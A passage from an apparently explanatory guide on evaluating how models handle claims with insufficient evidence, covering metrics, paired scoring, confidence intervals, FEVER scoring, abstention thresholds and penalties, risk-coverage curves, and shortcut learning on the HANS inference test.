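Their remedy is a combined score, F1 × (accuracy on answerable questions)². On the invented test, it gives 0.24 for Model A, 0.35 for Model B and 0 for Model C. But the square is arbitrary, and with the fourth power Model A would rank above Model B, scoring 0.21 to Model B's 0.17. Reporting F1 and accuracy separately lets readers apply their own weights.

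Model C has a low macro-F1 because its F1 is zero for both decisive labels. But Model B's macro-F1 of 0.77 does not by itself show that the model abstains on 30 percent of the settled items.

A model can get a false support rate of zero by never answering "supported". The rate also doesn't measure how reliable a "supported" verdict is. Of Model A's 68 "supported" answers, 28 (41 percent) are on insufficient items, compared with 3 of Model B's 31 (10 percent). A fair short report would give accuracy on settled items, recall for "insufficient" and the false support rate together.

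### How the mix of labels changes the ranking

If *π* is the share of insufficient items in a test, *r* is recall for "insufficient" and *s* is accuracy on the settled items, then

accuracy = *π* × *r* + (1 − *π*) × *s*

A builder can therefore change the ranking of models by changing *π*, even if each model behaves exactly as before on each kind of item:

| Share of insufficient items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
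|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 71% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| 33.3% | 68.3% | 76.7% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 47% | 82% | 60% |

Model A has the highest accuracy when fewer than a quarter of the items are insufficient, but at 60 percent even Model C beats it. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of insufficient items. If that share were 5 percent, Model B's precision for the "insufficient" label would fall from 60 to 14 percent. Recall and the two false-verdict rates would stay the same, because they are calculated only from the insufficient items.

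*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 87,026 claims to check against text and tables in Wikipedia. The evidence is insufficient for about 5 percent of claims overall, 6 percent in the development set, which researchers use while building a system, and 19 percent in the test set. A system that never answered "insufficient" could therefore reach 94 percent accuracy on the development set but only 81 percent on the test set.

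One of Aly and colleagues' models, given the correct evidence, had an F1 of 0.90 for "supported", 0.88 for "refuted" and 0.09 for "insufficient". They then added training examples labelled "insufficient", made by deleting a sentence or table from complete evidence. This raised the F1 for "insufficient" to 0.34 and lowered the other two by 0.01 each. The improvement would barely have changed overall accuracy, because so few of the claims were labelled "insufficient".

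### Scores for each construction family

The mix of construction families matters for the same reason. Suppose 30 of the 40 insufficient items in the invented test have unrelated evidence and 10 have unused sentences from a relevant document. Model B might get all 30 easy items right and only 6 of the 10 hard ones. Its overall recall is 90 percent, but on the hard family its recall is 60 percent and its false support rate is 30 percent. With 10 easy items and 30 hard ones, the same model would have an overall recall of 70 percent.

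This is why Qiu and colleagues ask for the score on every family, including the worst. Their results show that an average can mislead. The table gives DeBERTa's F1 for "insufficient" after training on different mixtures of families. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Trained on | Placeholder | Position-biased | Unrelated | Search near-miss | Cited paper | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
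| Three easy families | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.718 | 0.273 |
| Two hard families | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.698 | 0.652 |
| All five families | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.862 | 0.802 |

By the average, training on easy families beats training on hard ones. The worst-family score reverses that order by a wide margin.

The same problem affects collections of datasets. In AbstentionBench, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable general questions to nearly zero on the medical dataset MediQ.

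The worst family score tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy scores. If a model's true recall is 80 percent on each of five families of 20 items, its worst observed recall will average about 69 percent. The report should therefore give the number of items in each family.

### One point for a pair

The settled twins described earlier allow paired scoring, which counts a claim as correct only if the model gets both versions right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, apply this rule to groups of slightly altered test items and call the result "contrast consistency".

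The table shows how strategies that ignore the evidence do under this rule, if half of the settled versions are supported.

| Strategy | Items right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "insufficient" | 50% | 0% |
| Always "supported" | 25% | 0% |
| Always the claim's true verdict, from memory | 50% | 0% |
| One of the three labels at random | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| "Insufficient" half the time, otherwise a random verdict | 37.5% | 12.5% |
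| "Insufficient" half the time, otherwise the true verdict from memory | 50% | 25% |

A random guesser has a one in three chance of being right on each version, and so a one in nine chance on the pair. If a guesser answers "insufficient" with probability *q* and otherwise picks one of the other two answers at random, it gets a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*)/2. This probability peaks at 12.5 percent, when *q* is one half.

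Suppose that the 40 insufficient items are twins of 40 settled ones, on which the invented models have their usual accuracy. Model A gets 38 settled and 6 unsettled versions right. It must therefore get both versions right in at least 4 pairs, since 38 + 6 − 40 = 4, and can do so in at most 6. Its paired score is between 10 and 15 percent. Model B gets 28 settled and 36 unsettled versions right, so its paired score is between 60 and 70 percent. Model C scores zero.

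*How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) gives limits on how many pairs have both answers right when only the total number of correct answers is known. With *a* correct answers on *n* pairs, that number is at least *a* − *n* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most *a*/2, rounded down.

They also ask how many pairs a model would get right if its correct answers fell at random among the items. If all items are equally difficult, this share is roughly the square of the model's accuracy. A model with 75 percent accuracy would get about 56 of 100 pairs right by chance, so an actual score of 55 is slightly below that level. A model with 65 percent accuracy and 45 pairs right is above its chance level of 42, but the more accurate model is still the better one to use. In a test of insufficiency, a paired score far below the square of accuracy suggests that the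 model favours one kind of answer, as Model A does.

Qiu and colleagues also use a more lenient paired measure, which counts the pairs in which a model's confidence in the original verdict falls when insufficient evidence replaces the deciding evidence. After training on unrelated evidence, RoBERTa met this standard on 76.0 percent of pairs and recognised 95.6 percent of the insufficient versions. But it labelled both versions correctly in only 7.9 percent of pairs, because it was usually wrong when the deciding evidence was present.

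The strict rule also has drawbacks. A model can score zero by always abstaining or by always guessing, so the report still needs separate scores for the settled and unsettled versions. Label errors also do more damage, because if 5 percent of labels are wrong, nearly 10 percent of pairs contain an error. Gardner and colleagues point out that failure on such a set proves that a model lacks the ability, but success cannot prove the opposite because no set covers every possible variation.

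### Intervals for small test sets

Sets of hand-checked items are often small, which makes their scores imprecise. The usual 95 percent interval for a share *p* of *n* items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This works well for thousands of items but badly for a few dozen. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 questions. When a model gets everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, as if there were no uncertainty.

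Qiu and colleagues faced this problem when the placeholder-trained DeBERTa recognised none of their 54 hard items. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the observed results, fails as well, because every sample from 54 failures contains only failures. They therefore used the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which asks how high the true recall could be without making 54 failures in a row too improbable:

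(1 − *p*)⁵⁴ = 0.025

The solution is *p* = 0.066, so the data are compatible with a true recall of up to 6.6 percent. The right side is 0.025 rather than 0.05 because a two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary in general. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with *z* = 1.96 is

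(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's recall, 6 of 40 | 4% to 26% | 7% to 29% |
| Model B's recall, 36 of 40 | 81% to 99% | 77% to 96% |
| Model B's false support rate, 3 of 40 | −1% to 16% | 3% to 20% |
| DeBERTa's recall, 0 of 54 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.6% |

Model B's measured false support rate is 7.5 percent, but its actual rate could be as high as 20 percent. Even so, Model B clearly does better than Model A.

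These formulas assume that the items are independent. Two versions of one claim are not independent, so a paired score should count 114 pairs as 114 results, not 228. F1 needs a different method because it is not a simple average over items, and Bowyer and colleagues suggest a Bayesian one. No interval corrects for how the builder chose the items. Qiu and colleagues selected theirs for difficulty, so the 6.6 percent limit applies to items of that kind, not to missing evidence in general.

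### Joint scores for verdict and evidence

When a system has to find its own evidence, a correct label may be a lucky guess. The FEVER score therefore credits a correct "supported" or "refuted" label only if the system also returns at least one complete set of sentences that annotators recorded as deciding the claim. *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018) states that a system may submit no more than five sentences, so it cannot return everything it finds.

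A system needs no evidence to get credit for a correct "insufficient" label, because the annotators recorded none for those claims. A system that always answers "insufficient" therefore scores 33.3 percent on FEVER's balanced test set without retrieving any pages. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built labelled 50.9 percent of claims correctly but had a FEVER score of 31.9 percent. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that the winner of the competition scored 64.2 percent and that 8 of the 23 teams scored below 33.3 percent.

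The rule favours cautious systems. Suppose Models A and B both return complete evidence for half of the settled claims they label correctly. Model A's score falls from 68.3 to 36.7 percent and Model B's from 76.7 to 53.3 percent, while Model C's stays at 33.3 percent. Model B's lead over Model A doubles, though both are equally good at finding evidence.

The score can reward a label that is probably wrong. Suppose the correct label for a claim has a 60 percent chance of being "supported" and a 40 percent chance of being "insufficient", and the system has a 50 percent chance of returning complete evidence. "Supported" is more likely to be correct, but it earns 0.3 points on average, while "insufficient" earns 0.4.

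The FEVER score also does not measure whether a system searched properly before it answered "insufficient". For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", a system would get full marks for that answer whether it had read Shakira's page or retrieved only a page about a railway.

A system can lose marks for finding evidence that the annotators missed. After the competition, volunteers examined evidence that the systems had submitted for 618 claims. They found that 87 claims labelled "not enough information" should have been labelled "supported" or "refuted", and that 3 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted" should have had a different label. The volunteers concentrated on claims that many systems had got wrong, so these numbers do not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

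FEVEROUS partly fixes this problem by requiring a system to return a complete set of evidence to earn the point, whatever the label. Its annotators recorded the most relevant evidence even for claims they labelled as having insufficient evidence, so a system that always answers "insufficient" and returns no evidence scores zero. But deciding which sentences are necessary is harder when none of them settles the claim. Even across all three labels, pairs of annotators chose identical evidence for only 42 percent of claims, so a system may lose the point despite choosing reasonable evidence.

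Neither score measures whether a system can identify the missing fact. A researcher could test this with a separate question, such as "What would the text have to state to settle this claim?", and have people grade the replies. For the library leaflet, a good reply would say that the text would have to state the Sunday opening hours.

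## Penalising wrong answers: thresholds and the trade between risk and coverage

Wrong verdicts do more harm than abstentions, so a scoring rule can subtract points for a wrong verdict and give zero for an abstention. With a larger penalty, a model needs a higher chance of being right for an answer to be worth the risk.

### The rule and its threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is at least 0 and less than 1. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right earns on average

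*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile if this average is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns that condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer when *p* is above the threshold *t*.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

At *t* = 0.75, a model with an 80 percent chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 70 percent chance, it loses 0.2 points.

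An equivalent rule gives 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns *p* on average and abstaining earns *t*, so the threshold is the same. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* converts this version into the first one, so both rank models identically. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the threshold for any three rewards:

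*t* = (abstention − wrong) ÷ (right − wrong)

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 in a paper on pattern recognition. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) summarises it for two classes. The system should reject a case whenever the likelier class has a probability below *t*, and the relative costs of errors and rejections determine *t*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version for several classes that uses costs instead of points. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should reject when its top probability is at most 1 − *c*, so *c* corresponds to 1 − *t*.

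Chow assumed that the system knows the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that real systems usually don't, and cites work in which Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. A model that puts its chance of being right at 90 percent when the true chance is 70 percent will answer at a threshold of *t* = 0.75 and lose points on average.

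### Re-scoring the three models

The rule changes the ranking of the three invented models from the 120-item test. If "insufficient" counts as an abstention, Model A gives 76 right verdicts and 38 wrong ones, Model B gives 56 right and 4 wrong, and Model C gives no verdicts.

| Threshold *t* | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 56 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 52 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −38 | 44 | 0 |
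| 0.9 | −266 | 20 | 0 |

Without a penalty, A leads because it answers more often. The two models tie when 76 − 38*L* = 56 − 4*L*, where *L* is the penalty. B leads when the penalty is above about 0.59, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.37.

The average score per item can also be written as

share answered × (share of answers that are right − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

A model therefore scores better than constant abstention only if the share of its answers that are correct exceeds *t*. Model A gets 67 percent of its answers right and Model B gets 93 percent, so at any threshold above 0.93, Model C, which always abstains, would outscore both.

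### Giving credit for "insufficient"

This scoring gives no credit for correctly identifying insufficient evidence. Model B correctly calls 36 items insufficient and wrongly calls 24 settled items insufficient, but each of these 60 answers scores zero. A perfect model would score 80, and so would a model that answered every settled item correctly but declined the insufficient ones for an unrelated reason, such as their length.

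Chow's rule uses only the probability that an answer is right, not the reason that probability is low. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons to reject a case. In cases of ambiguity, the model cannot determine the right answer, either because the available information leaves it open or because the model is too simple to use that information. In cases of novelty, the case is unlike anything in the training data. Evidence is insufficient only where the information leaves the answer open, while the other causes concern the model.

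A test can separate the two by treating "insufficient" as an answer and adding "unsure" as the abstention. The following cost table gives points for each combination:

| Correct label | "Supported" | "Refuted" | "Insufficient" | "Unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Refuted | −3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Insufficient | −3 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The earlier derivation applies to each column. A model should choose "supported" or "refuted" if that label has a probability above 0.75, and "insufficient" if its probability is above 0.5. If no label passes its threshold, the model should reply "unsure". At most one label can pass, because the three probabilities add up to 1.

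On this table Model A scores −32, Model B 56 and Model C −40, out of a possible 120. A model that always replied "unsure" would score 0. If Model B had replied "unsure" to the 24 settled items it wrongly called insufficient, it would have scored 80.

The scoring has to penalise a wrong "insufficient". Without a penalty, that answer would never score below "unsure", so a model would have no reason to distinguish a gap in the evidence from its own doubt. Model C would also earn 40 points without reading anything. The penalty of 1 prevents this as long as no more than half of the items are insufficient.

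Ordinary accuracy has no such thresholds. Suppose a model assigns a 40 percent chance that the evidence supports a claim, 35 percent that it is insufficient and 25 percent that it refutes the claim. To maximise accuracy, the model should answer "supported", even though that verdict is probably wrong. Under the cost table, it should answer "unsure".

The penalties can also differ between verdicts. *The Data Replication Method* describes earlier proposals to set a separate threshold for each class. A builder who agrees with Qiu and colleagues that false support is the worst error could deduct 9 points for a wrong "supported", so a model would need to be more than 90 percent sure before accepting a claim.

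### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how a model performs at every level of caution, whereas a single threshold shows its performance at only one. Coverage is the share of items that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who described it in 2010.

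To draw the curve, a researcher has the model answer every item and give a confidence score for each answer. The researcher then sorts the items from most to least confident and calculates the risk for the first item, the first two, and so on. An invented test with five items gives:

| Item | Confidence | Answer | Coverage if the model stops here | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% |
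| 2 | 0.90 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.80 | Wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.60 | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

Someone who can tolerate no errors on this test should set the confidence cut-off above 0.80 and accept answers to only 40 percent of the items. A cut-off just below 0.60 doubles the coverage to 80 percent but raises the risk to 25 percent.

The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. With five equal steps, the area is the average of the five risks, or 0.197. It would be 0.13 if the two wrong answers had the lowest confidence and 0.71 if they had the highest. Accuracy is 60 percent in all three cases, so the areas differ only because of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

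This area is very sensitive to confident errors. Moving the first wrong answer in the table from third place to second adds 0.10, and moving it from second to first adds 0.20 more. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that this weight is excessive and proposes a different curve, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of items instead of the number accepted. In the example, the area under that curve is 0.16, and each move up by one place adds 0.04.

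### One confidence score for each item

A small labelling model gives each label a probability, which serves as a confidence score. When a language model only writes "insufficient", the researcher has to get a score by prompting it to rate its confidence, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or prompting it to evaluate its own answer.

Models often state only a few distinct confidence values, so items tie. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one program put tied items in an arbitrary order and calculated a separate risk after each, which added noise to the area under the risk-coverage curve. Tied items should be added to the curve together. In a second program, the risk fell to zero below the lowest coverage a method could reach, which favoured methods with many ties at the highest confidence.

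Without confidence scores, we can measure a model's risk at only one level of coverage. Model A has 95 percent coverage and 33 percent risk, and Model B has 50 percent coverage and 7 percent risk. These figures don't show which is better at choosing what to answer, because A might make fewer errors than B if it answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared methods at matched coverage. They took models that had learned to abstain through TruthRL, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They then took the same models before this training and withheld their least confident answers until both versions answered the same number of questions.

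TruthRL had the lower average risk because it answered more questions correctly, not because it chose better which ones to decline. When the comparison used a strong confidence measure, based on how much the meaning of repeated answers varied, the original model had got about 84 percent of the questions that either method declined wrong. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage, whereas a confidence cut-off can be moved at any time. The questions were factual and came without supplied evidence, so the result may not hold for judging whether a text settles a claim.

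### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Many tests of language models give no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is one reason models state plausible falsehoods. If a wrong answer also earns zero, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Developers choose and adjust models by such scores, so the models learn to guess. Of the ten widely used tests the paper examines, nine mark answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with factual errors.

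The argument applies less directly to a test in which "insufficient" is one of the labels, because a model can earn a point by recognising that evidence is missing. But scoring such a test by accuracy still rewards guessing when the model is unsure, as in the 40 percent example above.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

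| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini 20.2 percent, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining.

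Kalai and colleagues propose that every question should state how the test scores errors and abstentions. Some examinations for people already do this, including India's engineering entrance exam. If a test hides its penalty, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no imperfect model is likely to be best at every level of caution. A stated penalty lets one model adapt to each level. It also makes the grading fair even if the designer picked the threshold arbitrarily. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

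The 2026 paper tested the idea on four leading models of the time, again with SimpleQA. It compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a simple check against error, in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Each cell below shows the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
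|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a check that reduces errors. The second shows that penalising wrong answers is enough to reverse this, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule in the prompt also raised all four models' scores when no check was used.

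Kalai and colleagues also report that, with the rule stated, the check improved scores when wrong answers carried no penalty. That comparison is weaker because they changed the procedure for this case, having the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. The gain therefore does not show that abstaining can raise accuracy.

In all cases except one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

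### Whether a model follows the threshold

A model may abstain more under a stated scoring rule only because the prompt mentions abstaining. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated this effect from that of the rule itself. The main experiments used 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. Some prompts gave only the question, while others added the scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. The models received each kind of prompt with and without a line telling them to reply only with their answer or "I abstain".

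The table gives the average share of 500 questions on which the models abstained.

| Prompt | No scoring rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that named the abstention reply raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points; without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule would abstain at least as often at the higher threshold.

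A model that already abstained on 93 percent of questions had little room to abstain more, but this cannot fully explain why raising the threshold had so little effect. Four other models abstained on only 38 to 66 percent of the questions with the extra line, and raising the threshold increased that by at most 3.4 points. The restriction on format did not seem to cause the jump in abstention. An instruction to keep replies short lowered abstention, while permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold or format restriction, raised it to 55 percent.

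Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at any higher one. Without the extra line, the models broke this pattern on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and on 40 percent in the worst case.

Moon then gave each model the probability that its earlier answer was correct, so the model did not have to estimate it. The prompt also included that answer and the rule, and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they too hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions.

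The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon made each model answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. The probability it gave to "true" was its confidence score, which Moon adjusted using questions with known answers. A program kept only the answers whose adjusted score exceeded *t*.

| Threshold | Model decides, with the extra line: answered | Of those, right | Program decides: answered | Of those, right |
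|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

By design, the program became more selective as the threshold rose. It earned clearly more points than the models' own decisions at *t* = 0.5, but there was no clear difference at *t* = 0.75. The adjustment also depended on suitable questions to learn from. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another that included more obscure subjects, the program answered too often at *t* = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining.

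These findings may not carry over to the strongest models. The main models were small, the largest of the others had 32 billion parameters, and the four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more at higher thresholds. The questions also tested memory, whereas in a test with supplied evidence a model can point to a missing fact, which may be easier than estimating whether its recalled answer is correct. Ling and colleagues found a similar sensitivity to wording on logic problems with supplied premises, but they did not vary a threshold.

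A test with a stated rule should therefore use at least two thresholds on the same items. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and how the items it answers compare with those selected by a confidence measure at the same coverage.

### Who should set the threshold

The people who will use a system are best placed to choose the penalty, because it reflects a judgement about harm. If a newspaper thinks that one wrong published verdict does as much harm as nine right ones do good, its threshold is 0.9. If a tool only suggests claims for a human checker to read, a wrong suggestion might waste a quarter of the time that a right one saves. The penalty is then 0.25 and the threshold 0.2.

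The designer of a public test cannot know all these uses. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harms, which vary with the question, the application and the users. They accept an arbitrary threshold if the prompt states it, but acknowledge that people rarely state one when they ask a question. A test without a stated threshold is closer to ordinary use in that respect, and can show whether a model infers the stakes without being told.

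Ravikumar proposes publishing scores at several thresholds so that readers can use the ranking that fits their own costs. Re-scoring published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 shows how much the choice matters. Three of them are enough to illustrate it:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Rank by accuracy | Rank at *t* = 0.5 | Rank at *t* = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 1 | 1 | 5 |
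| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first at the higher threshold mainly because it declined 75 percent of the questions. All eight models scored below zero at both thresholds, so a program that never answered would have outscored them all. Including that program as a baseline keeps readers from assuming the top-ranked model is useful.

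Re-scoring takes almost no extra work, because it applies different penalties to one set of answers. But it cannot show whether a model would answer more cautiously if the prompt stated the penalty. Testing that requires a separate run for each stated threshold. A builder with a limited budget could run the test with stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then re-score each set of answers at the thresholds between them and label those scores as re-scored.

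High thresholds also require more items and cleaner labels. Model B scored 20 points at *t* = 0.9 with only four errors. If three of its abstentions had been wrong verdicts instead, it would have scored −7. One mistake in the answer key can lower a model's score by 10 points at that threshold, by turning a gain of 1 into a loss of 9.

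## What models do in natural language inference

Natural language inference is a simple setting for testing whether a model recognises insufficient evidence, because there is one premise, one hypothesis and nothing to search for. Models still often answer "entailment" or "contradiction" when the premise leaves the hypothesis open. Studies from 2026 cover what models do when words are missing and how they use "unknown" in logic problems, but the main results on word overlap, remembered facts and mistaken reference come from models released by early 2025.

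### Shared words taken for entailment

"John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore", and a model could get this right by predicting entailment whenever the premise contains the whole hypothesis. The same rule fails for "The Knights believed the story was awful", which begins with "The Knights believed the story" but doesn't entail it.

McCoy and Linzen (2018) built a test from sentences of this form in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*. They generated 200 pairs with the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", and kept the 88 that at least two of three online workers found sensible and labelled "not entailment". Five small neural networks trained on MNLI labelled 61 to 75 percent of ordinary MNLI items correctly, but 3 to 24 percent of the new pairs. Guessing would get 50 percent of the new pairs right.

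Even when the models answered correctly, they mostly used negation words as a shortcut. Most of the pairs they got right had a negation word in the premise, as in "They heard the tapes are of no importance" with the hypothesis "They heard the tapes". When the researchers removed the negation words, no model scored above 3 percent.

A year later, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, extended the idea to HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs made from sentence templates. It tests for three rules that a model might have learned:

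| Rule: a premise entails... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced |
| any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept |

In half of the HANS pairs, the premise entails the hypothesis. The other half have the single label "non-entailment", because McCoy and colleagues often found it unclear whether a pair was neutral or a contradiction. For example, "The actor was helped by the judge" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, but suggests not. HANS therefore shows when a model accepts a hypothesis that the premise doesn't support, but not whether the model can distinguish neutral pairs from contradictions.

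Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, labelled nearly every pair as entailment. In most cases they labelled fewer than 10 percent of the non-entailed pairs correctly. MNLI's training data has few counterexamples to the shortcut of inferring entailment from shared words. Among the training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are entailments and 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could learn to use the negation as a second shortcut for those pairs.

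BERT still has this problem. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training correctly classifies 1.4 percent of the non-entailed HANS examples in which the hypothesis is a run of words from the premise. Among the study's training methods that preserved accuracy on entailed examples, the most effective raised this to 19.3 percent.

Larger models do better, but unevenly. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave several of them HANS pairs without worked examples. The first three columns of scores below show accuracy on non-entailed pairs for each rule, and the last shows average accuracy on entailed pairs.

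| Model | Shared words | Run of words | Grammatical unit | Entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 96.4% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 82.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 98.2% |

GPT-4 was never misled by rearranged words, but it failed on about a quarter of the non-entailed runs of words. Mistral-7B scored about as well on those runs, but it also rejected nearly half of the real entailments, so part of its success comes from a bias against answering "entailment". Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on grammatical units to 94.0 percent but lowered its score on runs of words to 61.3 percent.

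Worked examples in the prompt can help or hurt. When Yuan and colleagues added three from MNLI, LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs fell from between 35 and 54 percent to below 4 percent for every rule. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not been trained to follow instructions did poorly on HANS without examples, but much better with even one. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Madaan and colleagues seem to have drawn theirs from the dataset under test, whereas MNLI examples may lead a model to treat word overlap as a sign of entailment.

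Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the errors that the largest Llama 3.1 model made on ordinary MNLI items, and every one involved some ambiguity. By 2024, then, researchers could learn little more from MNLI about the best models' mistakes, although GPT-4 still made errors on specially built pairs.

### Answers that survive the loss of the nouns

A more recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026), deleted every noun from both sentences, removing words that a reader would need, and asked models for the same three labels as before. In an invented example, the premise "The committee approved the budget in March" becomes "The approved the in", and the hypothesis "The committee did not approve the budget" becomes "The did not approve the".

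They measured how much of a model's performance above chance remained:

*R* = 100 × (*s*₁ − *c*) ÷ (*s*₀ − *c*)

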